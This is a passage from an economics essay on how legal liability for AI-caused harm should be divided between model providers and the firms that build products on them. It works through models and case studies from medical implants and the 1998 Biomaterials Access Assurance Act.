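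Some evidence suggests that liability on users affects the firms that supply them. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied American states that capped damages for pain and suffering and similar losses between 1985 and 2005. The caps reduced what doctors could expect to lose in malpractice suits but did not target the makers of medical instruments. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower where caps were in force, and most of the drop came after five years. The drop was much larger in fields with frequent malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics. Galasso and Luo found no such effect on measuring and testing instruments outside medicine, which makes a general decline in invention a less likely explanation.

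Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that help them avoid bad outcomes, and inventors respond to that demand. Liability can also discourage doctors from trying risky devices that would help patients, but this effect was smaller on average. The study is encouraging for pass-through, but patents measure invention, not safety, and some of the devices that doctors buy defensively may do little for patients. Practising doctors also accounted for a sizeable part of the fall in patenting, and they already know what other doctors worry about, whereas a model provider has to learn its customers' concerns from them.

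### When the user of a product should pay

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) worked out when liability on the user of a product is enough. They had in mind products with which a buyer may injure someone else, such as guns, cars and lawnmowers. An integrator resembles the buyer in some ways, since it uses a supplier's component and may injure a third party with it.

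In their model the manufacturer spends x per unit on safety, and the user spends y on precautions. The chance that a unit injures someone is π(x, y), which falls as either of them spends more, and an injury does damage d. The cost of a unit to society is therefore

x + y + π(x, y)d

The law decides how much of d each of them pays. Hay and Spier assume that many manufacturers compete, that they can all afford to pay damages, and that buyers can see how safe a product is before they buy it. Manufacturers cannot see or control what users do afterwards.

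If users can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule is to hold only them liable. Users then take the right precautions and demand the right safety features, as the robot maker does when it pays for testing. They also buy the right quantity, because the price plus their expected damages equals the full cost of the product. Making the manufacturer pay for all the harm would remove users' reason to be careful.

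The insolvency problem affects manufacturers too. Users who cannot pay for all the harm care too little about safety features, so manufacturers give them the cheap and dangerous products they want. Hay and Spier propose residual-manufacturer liability for this case. A user with assets w pays as much of the damage d as it can, and the manufacturer pays the remainder, d − w. If users are alike, this is the best of the strict liability rules Hay and Spier consider. Users still take too few precautions, because no rule can make them pay more than they have. But the manufacturer and the user together now bear the full damage, so the manufacturer makes the product as safe as it should be and the price reflects the remaining risk.

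### An integrator with $300,000

Suppose the robot maker has only $300,000 in assets. After an accident that causes $1 million of harm, it pays $300,000 and the victim bears the other $700,000. The supplier's testing would reduce the chance of an accident by 1 in 10,000, which saves the robot maker $30 on average. The robot maker won't pay a $40 premium to save $30, so the supplier doesn't do the testing, even though the testing would prevent an average of $100 of harm. The testing would be worth buying only if the robot maker had at least $400,000 in assets.

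Residual liability would make the supplier pay the missing $700,000. The testing would then save the supplier $70 and cost it $40, so the supplier would do it without any premium.

| Robot maker's assets | Rule | Saving to the robot maker | Saving to the supplier | Does the supplier do the testing? | Testing and damages, per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or more | Integrator pays | $100 | $0 | Yes | $140 |
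| $300,000 | Integrator pays what it can | $30 | $0 | No | $60 |
| $300,000 | Supplier pays the rest | $30 | $70 | Yes | $140 |

The last column gives the two firms' combined cost. In the second row they pay $60 per robot, although each robot does $200 of harm, so the robots are too cheap and the robot maker sells too many. In the third row the firms bear the full cost, as they do when the robot maker is solvent.

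If the testing cost $80 instead of $40, the supplier would not do it just to save $70. It would need at least $10 from the robot maker. The robot maker would pay that to save $30, but only if it could verify the work. So residual liability reduces the need for a contract about safety but does not remove it.

A rich integrator can behave like an insolvent one. Hay and Spier note that their results would be similar for users who have plenty of money but a low chance of being held responsible. If the robot maker pays for only three accidents in ten, the testing again saves it $30. Residual liability would be a poor remedy here, because victims who never win a case against the robot maker may not win one against its supplier either. Bertolini's single defendant would help these victims more.

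### Integrators that differ from each other

Residual liability can do more harm than good when users differ and manufacturers cannot tell them apart. Hay and Spier show this with a product that costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99% cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the manufacturer isn't liable either, the price is $10 and everyone buys. This is the best outcome because even the harmful buyers value the product at a cent more than the $310 total of its production cost and the harm they cause.

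Under residual liability the manufacturer expects to pay an average of $3 per buyer, so it has to charge $13. That is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they leave. Only harmful buyers remain, and the price rises to $310. For every hundred potential buyers, the benefit to society falls from about $296 to one cent.

Hay and Spier chose extreme numbers, and the effect can go the other way. If harmful buyers are more sensitive to price than other buyers, a higher price drives them away first, and residual liability works better than liability on users alone. It is hard to say which case is closer to the AI market. A free homework helper might close if its provider raised prices, while a company selling reckless medical advice at a large profit might continue. But a provider that runs its own model, unlike Hay and Spier's manufacturers, could charge the medical company more or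 refuse to serve it. Hay and Spier compare their problem with employers' liability for their employees, and point out that an employer can supervise and dismiss employees. A provider that sells access through an API is somewhere between their manufacturer and an employer.

Differences in wealth distort safety rather than quantity. Suppose some robot makers have no assets, others can pay damages in full, and suppliers can't tell them apart. Under residual liability, a supplier has to charge the penniless firms $140 above the ordinary cost of the model: $40 for testing and $100 for the damages it will have to pay for them. A solvent firm pays its own damages, so at this price it would pay for accidents twice. Suppliers compete for the solvent firms by offering them a safer model. If that model sold for less than $140 extra, the penniless firms would buy it too, since they care only about price,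 and the supplier would be left with their damages. So the safer model also sells for $140 extra, and the supplier spends all of it on safety, even if everything after the first $40 prevents less harm than it costs.

Whether this waste is worth accepting depends on how many users are insolvent. Hay and Spier prefer residual liability above some proportion and liability on users alone below it. The problem should be milder between businesses than between a gun maker and its customers, because a supplier can ask an integrator for its accounts or proof of insurance.

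Hay and Spier also leave out the cost of the legal system, so in practice the unpaid damages would have to be large enough to justify bringing another defendant into court. They consider only one manufacturer. They ask where responsibility should end when a harmful act involves several products, as in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, where the bomber used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck to destroy a federal building, but they don't answer the question. If a robot maker were insolvent, the same question would arise about its model provider, data vendor and tool makers.

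### What has to be true for integrator liability to be enough

The integrator has to be able to pay for many accidents. Hay and Spier assume that each user causes at most one injury, but a fault in a vision model is present in every robot that uses it. A company with $5 million could pay for one accident and still be bankrupt after twenty. Insurance would help it pay, but could also weaken its interest in safety. Geistfeld points out that a fully insured buyer gains nothing from a safer product if its premium stays the same. He cites an American government study which found that product liability insurers in the 1970s rarely adjusted their prices to the risk. A robot maker with that kind of policy would not pay for the testing.

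The integrator also has to be able to observe the supplier's effort. Accident records reveal it only slowly, and Geistfeld remarks that buyers could take a long time to learn from experience that a risk was 2 in 10,000 and not 1 in 10,000, which is the difference that the testing makes. Documentation from the supplier could help, though it doesn't prove that the supplier did the work it describes. Google argued in a 2025 submission to the US government, quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, that developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers but should give them "information and documentation". Google has an obvious interest in that arrangement.

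Hay and Spier would have the user pay first because buyers can see how safe a product is, while manufacturers cannot see how carefully people use it. A model provider, however, may be able to monitor an integrator's use through its API, while the integrator cannot see how thoroughly the provider tested the model. The case for making the integrator pay first is therefore weaker.

If the integrator cannot observe the supplier's work, it may be able to use a contract that pays by results. The supplier could promise to cover any damages its component causes, and would then test the component to protect itself. According to Geistfeld, a buyer can also learn from a refusal, since a seller who won't give a full warranty probably has an unsafe product. The promise works only if the integrator can prove which component failed, the supplier can pay, and a court enforces the promise in full. Whether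 AI suppliers agree to such terms is a separate question.

Geistfeld explains that when buyers are well informed, even a monopolist would normally do best by selling a safe product at a high price. In the robot example, a monopolist that dropped the testing would save $40 but would have to cut its price by $100. This argument assumes that safety has a constant cost per unit, but much of the work on a foundation model is a single large expense for one version that goes to every customer. A robot maker whose product could kill someone may want far more testing than the provider's typical customer would pay for. If no other provider offers it, the robot maker has to accept the standard model, add its own safeguards or make the component itself. Coase saw bringing work inside the firm as a way to avoid costly bargains. Many integrators could write their own tools, but very few could train their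 own foundation model.

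## The view that suppliers will spend too little on safety

In the robot example, the supplier tests its vision model because the robot maker can verify the testing and pays extra for it. Real buyers often can't verify testing, because a tested model and an untested one may do equally well in a demonstration. A supplier that pays no damages and cannot prove that it tested its model has little reason to test it, however rich and careful the robot maker is.

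A supplier may do too little safety work even when buyers can see it. A model provider sells one model to many customers and collects only part of what they gain from its safety work. It may also leave that work to an integrator that is legally required to do it.

### Work that the buyer cannot see

Safety effort that the buyer cannot observe or verify is called hidden effort. Suppose the robot maker pays all damages and cannot tell whether the supplier has spent the $40 on testing. The supplier gets the same price either way, so it skips the testing and keeps the $40. It can promise to test, but it would lose nothing by breaking the promise. The robot maker expects this and pays only what an untested model is worth, so both firms miss out on the $60 gain from testing.

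The supplier decides differently if it bears a share s of the loss. The share could come from a statute, a contribution claim or an indemnity. Testing now saves the supplier 100s dollars per robot, so it tests if

100s ≥ 40

or, in other words, if its share is at least 40%. The robot maker doesn't have to verify the testing or prove which component failed, since the supplier pays its share of every accident.

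The robot maker may also have hidden work to do, and it has no financial reason to do it if the supplier pays for everything. Suppose the robot maker can remove another $60 of expected harm by spending $30 per robot on supervising installation. It bears the remaining share of the loss, 1 − s, so it will supervise only if 60(1 − s) is at least 30, which means the supplier's share can be at most 50%. Both firms do their part only if the supplier's share is between 40% and 50%.

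If the testing costs $60 instead of $40, it is still worth doing, but the supplier will do it only if it bears at least 60% of the loss. At that cost, no division of the loss leads both firms to take precautions. The table shows who takes precautions at each share, and the combined cost of precautions and remaining harm per robot. It assumes the two savings add up, so both precautions together reduce expected harm from $200 to $40.

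| Supplier's share of the loss | If testing costs $40 | If testing costs $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Integrator only, $170 | Integrator only, $170 |
| 40% to 50% | Both, $110 | Integrator only, $170 |
| Above 50% but below 60% | Supplier only, $140 | Neither, $200 |
| 60% or more | Supplier only, $140 | Supplier only, $160 |

In the last column, the two firms could bring the cost down to $130 if both acted. No split of the loss brings it below $160, and a 55–45 split leads to a higher cost than putting the whole loss on either firm.

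The economist Bengt Holmström described the general problem in 1982, in work on teams whose members cannot observe each other's effort. Each member pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only a share of the benefit, and the shares cannot total more than 100%. Here the supplier needs 60% and the robot maker 50%, for a total of 110%.

The range from 40% to 50% exists only because each firm has a single precaution that it either takes or doesn't. Most safety work can be done more or less thoroughly. A firm that bears half of the loss stops when its last dollar prevents $2 of harm, although it should continue until the last dollar prevents $1. When effort can vary in this way, every split of the loss leaves some worthwhile work undone.

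One solution is to make each firm pay the full damages, with one payment going to the victim and the other to the state. Each firm then gains the full benefit of its own precautions. But if both take precautions, they pay a total of $80 per robot for $40 of expected harm, which makes robots too expensive. The firms would also have a strong motive to settle quietly with victims.

Courts could also address the problem by basing liability on what each firm did. A court can order disclosure after an accident and may discover what the buyer could not. If a supplier that skipped testing had to pay the whole loss, it would face $140 in expected damages, even if the robot maker supervised installation. Testing would cost the supplier $60 and reduce its expected damages to at most $40, a saving of at least $100. This approach works only if the court can tell what testing the supplier did and how much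 it should have done.

### Accuracy from the supplier, checking by the integrator

The same conflict arises when a professional relies on an AI system that may hallucinate, or give a confident but false answer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares liability on the system's developer (the supplier) with liability on the professional (the integrator).

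In this example, a doctor is deciding whether to operate. The operation is worth V to the doctor, but with probability q the patient is unsuitable and the operation does harm H, which is larger than V. The doctor also suffers a reputational loss of d if the operation is harmful. The doctor can ask an AI system first. With probability r the system is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. The supplier can spend money to raise r above a publicly known baseline, but nobody else can see whether it has. The doctor can check the answer at a cost of k, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m.

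If the doctor operates after every favourable answer without checking, the chance of harm is

q(1 − r)/2

because the patient has to be unsuitable, the system has to hallucinate, and the coin toss has to come out wrong. Checking multiplies this chance by 1 − m.

When the doctor pays for the harm, the doctor makes the right decisions about using the system, checking its answers and operating, but the supplier leaves reliability at the baseline. The price depends on how reliable the system is expected to be, so an improvement that nobody sees does not raise it. In this model, the supplier also cannot signal higher quality by charging more.

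When the supplier pays the damages, it improves the system until a further gain in reliability would cost more than it saves. That saving is qH/2 per unit of reliability if the doctor doesn't check, and (1 − m)qH/2 if the doctor does. With the supplier liable, the doctor risks only their reputation and may stop checking.

The table below shows the formulas' results for the values used in one of the paper's charts: V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. The joint profit counts all the harm as a cost to one of the two parties, so it also measures the benefit to society.

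| Baseline reliability | Who pays for harm | Final reliability | Does the doctor check? | Chance of harm | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doctor | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Supplier | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 90% | Doctor | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Supplier | 98% | No | 0.25% | 2.60 |

Liability on the doctor works better when the system is mediocre, because the doctor's checking prevents more harm than the supplier's extra work does. Once the system is good enough, the doctor no longer finds checking worthwhile under either rule, so liability on the doctor only removes the supplier's reason to improve. On these numbers, liability on the supplier becomes the better rule at a baseline reliability of about 65%.

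De Chiara and colleagues prove a more general version. For risky decisions like this one, integrator liability can be strictly better only if it gets the integrator to check, and supplier liability is always better once the baseline is high enough. When the risk is low enough that the integrator would go ahead even without advice, the choice of rule affects only the supplier's effort, so supplier liability is better at any baseline.

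They conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. It may also differ between tasks, since a model can be very reliable on common illnesses and poor on rare ones. A legislature would find it hard to write a statute that accounts for both kinds of variation.

Better checking does not always improve safety. In the example, a doctor who catches 80% of hallucinations cuts the supplier's saving from greater reliability by 80%, from 3 to 0.6 per unit. If the supplier pays for harm and expects good checking, it may choose a lower reliability than is efficient.

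A conditional rule can do better than always holding the integrator liable or always holding the supplier liable. Under this rule, the supplier is liable if the integrator checks the AI's answer, and the integrator is liable if it doesn't. For moderately reliable systems, this can lead the integrator to check and the supplier to invest. If the court can verify that the integrator checked, always holding the integrator liable is better than the other two rules only in the narrow set of cases where the integrator's reputation matters little, the court cannot verify what the check found, and checking the system's answers is worthwhile.

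The result of the check matters because a doctor with little reputation at stake could discover a hallucination, say nothing and operate anyway, leaving the supplier to pay. The rule also encourages checks that serve only to shift liability. If the system is very reliable, the integrator may decide not to check, and the supplier then escapes liability and stops investing. De Chiara and colleagues warn that proving all this in court may be difficult and expensive.

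If the doctor could see the supplier's work, integrator liability would lead both to make the right effort, much as in Hay and Spier's model. The case for supplier liability therefore depends on the work being hidden, which seems realistic for training data and internal testing, and on the two parties having no contract that makes payments depend on accidents. De Chiara and colleagues doubt that such contracts are practical, partly because product liability law often forbids firms to limit their exposure. But the new European directive forbids only limits on liability to the victim. A supplier that agreed to bear enough of the loss would have a reason to invest in safety even if the law made only the doctor liable.

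### One model, many customers

Some of a provider's safety work is visible. Providers publish test results, and large customers can run tests themselves. Tsoy analyzes a market in which integrators see the provider's work perfectly and pay for all accidents. The firms act in this order:

1. The provider decides how many safety examples to add to its model.
2. It negotiates a fee with each integrator separately.
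3. Each integrator decides how many examples of its own to add.
4. The integrators compete for customers.

The provider pays no damages, but it can charge more for a model that saves its customers money. To shorten the earlier formula for the effective amount of safety training, write N for n + 1, so that integrator i has kᵢ + N^ρ. Its cost per unit of sales is

a + b/(kᵢ + N^ρ)^β

where a is the cost that no amount of safety training would remove, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β describes how quickly they fall. An integrator adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. Its total then reaches a target level

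K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the cost of one of its own examples, and A is how much profit it loses when its unit cost rises by a dollar. It therefore adds K − N^ρ examples, or none if the provider has already reached the target. As long as the integrator adds any examples, the provider's work doesn't change how safe the product is. It only changes how much the integrator has to do.

An extra example from the provider saves all m integrators some of their own work, but the provider collects only its bargaining share φ of the saving. If λₚ is the cost of one of the provider's examples and integrators pay by subscription, the provider chooses

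N = (φmρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

The level that would maximise the industry's total profit has the same formula without φ.

Suppose 400 travel agencies use one model, all examples cost the same, and both φ and ρ are one half. The provider adds about 10,000 examples, although 40,000 would be best for the industry. If each agency's target K is 300, the provider's examples count for 100 toward that, and each agency adds 200 of its own. If the provider added 40,000, each agency would need to add only 100. The industry therefore pays for about 90,000 examples instead of 80,000, and the chatbots are equally safe.

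So a provider may do only a quarter of what it should without making any product less safe. The harm is duplicated work. The result is different if the agencies add no examples of their own, which happens when the provider's own work already takes them past their target. The provider then chooses

N = (φmρβbA/λₚ)^(1/(1 + ρβ))

and nobody makes up for what it leaves out. If φ and ρ are again one half, β is 1 and the agencies don't compete with each other, the provider supplies about 63% of the best amount, and the accident costs that training can reduce are about 26% higher than they should be.

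The more reassuring result depends on the strong assumption that an integrator can replace the provider's work by buying more examples. This is plausible for teaching a chatbot not to give legal advice, but less so for fixing a weakness deep in the model that the integrator doesn't know about, or for a small firm with no one who can train models. If only the provider can do the work and it does too little, the product is less safe. Tsoy also assumes that all integrators are alike and considers only ordinary errors, not catastrophic ones.

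The provider does too little safety work in this model because it pays for the work before negotiating. In the earlier robot example, the two firms agreed on a premium before the testing. The supplier was sure of recovering its $40, and the bargaining share affected only how they split the remaining $60. If the supplier tests first, it has already spent the $40 when they negotiate, and they bargain over the full $100 that the testing saves. The supplier then tests only if its bargaining share is at least 40%. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

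A single robot maker could solve this problem by paying for the safety work in advance. This is harder with 400 travel agencies, because each would like the others to pay for work that benefits them all. Competition between providers doesn't help much either. When Tsoy adds rival providers to the model, integrators pay lower fees but the provider does the same amount of safety work, because a better alternative doesn't change the value of an extra example.

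A regulator could instead require more safety work from the provider. In the travel agency example, a minimum of 40,000 examples would save the industry the cost of 10,000. Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum raises total profit whenever integrators still do some training themselves, but too strict a minimum could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidizing the provider's safety work would also lead it to do more.

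### Whether dividing the damages changes anything

Making the supplier pay a large enough share of the damages gets it to do safety work that others can't see. In Tsoy's model, however, dividing the existing damages between the provider and the integrators doesn't change anyone's effort or profit, because the provider charges higher fees to compensate.

The robot example shows why. Suppose each robot is worth $400 to the two firms before damages. They negotiate the supplier's fee after the supplier has decided whether to test, and they split what is left after damages equally. If the robot maker pays all damages, a tested model leaves $300 to split and an untested one leaves $200. The supplier's fee is half of that, $150 or $100, so testing raises its fee by $50 per robot.

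Now suppose each firm pays half of the damages. The supplier then negotiates a fee of $200 whether or not the model is tested. With a tested model, it expects to pay $50 in damages and keep $150. With an untested model, it expects to pay $100 and keep $100. These are the same amounts it kept before, so testing is still worth $50 to the supplier, but the $50 now comes from lower damages instead of a higher fee.

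If the testing is hidden, the fee cannot depend on it, and only the damages matter:

| | Supplier's gain from testing if the robot maker pays all damages | Supplier's gain from testing if each pays half |
|---|---|---|
| The robot maker sees the testing before negotiating | $50, from a higher fee | $50, from lower damages |
| The robot maker never sees the testing | $0 | $50, from lower damages |

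The testing costs $40, so the supplier skips it only if the robot maker cannot see whether it was done and pays all the damages. Bills that would make developers and deployers share liability should therefore have the most effect on safety work that deployers cannot see. For visible work on a shared model, the bills would mostly change prices.

This applies only when the law divides damages that someone already pays. If the law makes the provider pay for harm that nobody paid for before, total liability rises. In Tsoy's model, this has two opposite effects on safety work. Preventing accidents is worth more because they cost more, but the business is also less profitable, so there are fewer sales over which to spread the cost of prevention. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

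### Leaving the work to the integrator

A supplier may also do less because it knows that the integrator has to do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this using a minimum level of safety set by a regulator. They find that imposing a minimum on the integrator alone can make the final product less safe than having no minimum.

In the simplest version of their model, the supplier first brings the product to a safety level x, and the integrator then adds y. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals the final safety, x + y. The cost of each firm's work is the square of its contribution, which means that the first improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive. If the firms share revenue equally, their profits are

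supplier: ½(x + y) − x²

integrator: ½(x + y) − y²

Without a floor, each firm contributes 0.25, the point at which a little more work would cost as much as it brings in. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm makes about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the integrator to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the firms already provide. If the supplier does nothing, the integrator has to provide the full 0.49 itself. That costs it 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The supplier also receives 0.245 and has no costs, so it makes more than the 0.19 it made before. It therefore cuts its effort from 0.25 to 0, and final safety falls to 0.49.

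A weaker safety floor can reduce final safety by almost a quarter. With these values, the supplier prefers to do nothing once the floor is above 0.375, and the integrator then does just enough to comply. A floor above 0.50 raises safety, but largely at the integrator's expense. At 0.60, the supplier contributes only about 0.05 and the integrator makes no profit.

| Floor | Supplier's effort | Integrator's effort | Final safety | Supplier's profit | Integrator's profit |
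|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on the integrator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on the integrator | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the supplier and 1.00 on the integrator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last row shows that suitable floors on both firms can double safety and make both firms richer. Without floors, each firm ignores the revenue that its work brings to the other. Both would gain from a promise to do more, but each would then have a reason to break it unless floors made it binding.

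The firms can reduce the problem by renegotiating their shares once they know about the floor. If they choose the shares that maximise their joint profit under a floor of 0.49, the supplier takes about 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, nearly as much as before. But final safety is still only 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 cases of a larger model, where firms invest in both safety and performance, and found harmful floors under three rules for bargaining over revenue. They proved that, with costs of this quadratic form, a harmful floor exists whenever both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation.

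In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the effect to that of a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers. A large supplier might then relax its own quality controls, since every restaurant has to inspect the food anyway.

In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a floor on the integrator never reduces the supplier's effort. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost function and their simpler treatment of bargaining and competition. In their model, an integrator not subject to the 0.49 floor adds 0.25 whatever the supplier has done. If the supplier does nothing, the product ends up at 0.25, so the supplier has a reason to contribute. The floor removes that reason by forcing the integrator to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's integrators always make up any shortfall from their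 target K, so a floor below K changes nothing.

The models also differ in how the firms divide the money. A supplier that receives a fixed share of revenue doesn't pay for the extra work it leaves to the integrator. In Tsoy's model the supplier does pay, because an integrator that expects to do more work negotiates a lower fee. This is why even a floor above K doesn't lead the supplier to do less. Many integrators buy access to an AI model at a published price per use, which doesn't exactly match either arrangement. A supplier is more likely to leave work to others if its price doesn't depend on how much work it leaves.

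A safety floor also differs from liability for damages. A floor forces the integrator to reach a certain level of safety whatever the supplier has done, but gives it no reason to go further. Liability for damages rewards every improvement without guaranteeing any particular level. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or something else.

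The same example gives a different result if there is no floor but each unit of safety saves the integrator 0.2 in damages. The integrator now contributes 0.35 instead of 0.25. The supplier still contributes 0.25, because its share of revenue hasn't changed, and final safety rises to 0.60. The supplier does no less than before, but still less than it should, because it ignores what its work saves the integrator in damages.

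Negligence is closer to a minimum requirement, because a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm it causes. Suppose courts judged the integrator by the safety of the finished product and held the supplier to no standard. If they required slightly less safety than the two firms would have achieved anyway, the supplier could respond by spending less on safety.

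## The view that suppliers should be shielded, and what happened in implants, reactors and small aircraft

Making a supplier liable gives it a reason to test its component more thoroughly, but also a reason to stop selling to customers who might get it sued. Some lawyers and economists worry more about suppliers refusing to sell than about suppliers neglecting safety. They want the law to shield certain suppliers from liability and leave the integrator to pay.

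### Why a supplier may leave

A company that makes plastics, chips or foundation models sells to many industries and may earn little from any one of them. It also knows less than its customers about how they use its product. If sales to one industry start to result in large claims against the company, it can charge that industry more or stop supplying it.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, study this choice in the market for medical implants. A model in the 2019 version of their paper has a single supplier of a material that implant makers cannot do without. The material costs nothing to produce, but the supplier expects to lose l in damages and legal costs on every unit it sells for implants. After paying for their own development work, implant makers can afford anything from 0 to 1 for a unit, spread evenly, so a share 1 − p of them buy at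 price p. The supplier's profit from implants, per potential buyer, is

(p − l)(1 − p)

which is highest at a price of (1 + l)/2. Once l reaches 1, no price that an implant maker could afford would cover the supplier's expected loss.

The table shows this in dollars. It assumes that the richest implant maker can afford $100 per unit and that the supplier's other markets are together 99 times as large as the implant market. Profits are per potential implant maker.

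| Expected liability per unit | Price to implant makers | Share of implant makers that buy | Profit from implants | Profit from all markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | 50% | $25 | $2,500 |
| $50 | $75 | 25% | $6 | $2,481 |
| $100 or more | Supplier leaves | 0% | $0 | $2,475 |

The supplier loses 1% of its profit by leaving the implant market, while the implant makers lose a material they need. Even a supplier with a sound component will leave if defending the component in court costs more than the market is worth.

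Several things can make a supplier leave sooner than in the model. If it has to charge every industry the same price, raising that price to cover implant lawsuits also loses it sales elsewhere. Its success in other markets makes it a more attractive defendant, because lawyers prefer to sue companies that can pay. It could ask each implant maker for an indemnity, but negotiating with many small firms may cost more than their orders are worth, and an indemnity from a bankrupt firm is worth little.

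If a product does more harm than it is worth, society benefits when a supplier refuses to sell to the product's maker or charges a very high price. But a supplier that cannot tell safe customers from dangerous ones drives away both, as Hay and Spier found with residual liability.

### Five cents of polymer

For about thirty years, DuPont and other large chemical companies sold plastics to makers of medical implants, although implants brought in only 0.005% as much revenue as the other uses of these materials. DuPont told buyers that it did not make the materials for medical use and told them to rely on their own medical judgment. It often cited the scientific literature on adverse reactions.

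One of DuPont's customers, Vitek, was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked the joints at first, but after several years they found that many were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. Galasso and Luo report that DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, so the company would have had to sell enough polymer for 800 million joints to bring in $40 million.

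Recipients of silicone breast implants sued suppliers including General Electric and Union Carbide. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants (those that stay in the body for more than 30 days), and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

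DuPont won its cases because the common law already protected suppliers of parts and raw materials. But it had to go to court to use that protection, and the legal costs were too high for such a small line of business, even though it kept winning. A model provider with a good defence under the component parts doctrine could face the same problem.

### What happened to new implants

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on invention using American patents from 1985 to 1995, which they sorted into nearly 2,700 narrow categories of medical device. They counted a category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. They compared implant categories with other medical devices before and after 1990, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the lawsuits might have discouraged inventors of those directly.

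If implants had kept pace with other devices, each implant category would have had about 1.54 patents per year after 1990. The actual figure was 0.56, or 36%, lower. The gap appeared in 1990 and widened over the next five years, as more suppliers left.

The loss of suppliers is a convincing explanation for much of the fall in implant patenting by American companies, though perhaps not all of it. Even if every supplier had stayed, invention could have fallen because patients became afraid of implants or because implant makers feared lawsuits of their own. But foreign companies selling in the United States faced the same patients and courts, and American companies' implant patenting fell relative to theirs. The foreign companies could buy materials more easily from suppliers abroad. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations compared with other procedures.

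Applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market high-risk implants also fell relative to those for other high-risk devices, by half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. Patenting fell among companies of every size, but somewhat less among the six largest. The largest companies could afford to give suppliers insurance and indemnities, and may have had better access to suppliers abroad.

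Patenting of the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. The chemical companies developed polymers mainly for their other customers, so losing the implant business hardly affected their research. This doesn't rule out an effect of liability on their safety effort, because the study measures innovation, and a patent for a new plastic doesn't show how that plastic behaves in a human jaw. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing implants at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they describe the calculation as illustrative, and it does not fully count the injuries that some of those implants would have caused.

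### The 1998 shield

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of raw materials and bulk components for implants. A supplier keeps the protection only if its material is not itself defective and the supplier takes no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. These conditions resemble those of the component parts doctrine, but the act lets a supplier ask the court to dismiss it from a case before most of the legal costs arise. In the act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it five times and succeeded every time.

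Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years. It did not rise above that level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo treat the link between the recovery and the act as suggestive, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better indemnities.

The act probably did little to reduce safety. A polymer maker can control the quality of its polymer, and it remains liable if the polymer is defective. It has much less control over the shape of an artificial jaw or the choice of patients. But under the condition on testing, a supplier that helps an implant maker test how its material wears inside the body risks losing its protection, even though such tests could prevent injuries.

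A shield also leaves some victims with nobody to pay them. Vitek was bankrupt, so a patient with no claim against DuPont had little prospect of compensation. Congress took a different approach to vaccines, whose makers had been leaving the market in the 1970s and 1980s. A 1986 law limited the makers' liability but also set up a scheme to compensate people injured by vaccines, without requiring them to prove fault.

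### Lawsuits against the makers of devices

The implant lawsuits hit suppliers that earned almost nothing from the implants. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied lawsuits against medical device makers and found a smaller loss of innovation and some gain in safety.

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them were defendants in 37 large groups of lawsuits, which Galasso and Luo say covered more than 215,000 individual cases. While the litigation lasted, typically about seven years, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to market a new device of the kind at issue. The drop was about half as large for other companies that made the same kind of device. New products recovered soon after the litigation ended. The defendants did not slow their introduction of other kinds of device, even closely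 related ones, and they did not patent less.

Devices that companies introduced during litigation had fewer reported problems than earlier ones, and a smaller share of those problems were injuries or deaths. Devices introduced after the litigation did better still. During the litigation, companies also filed more patents that mentioned safety or faults.

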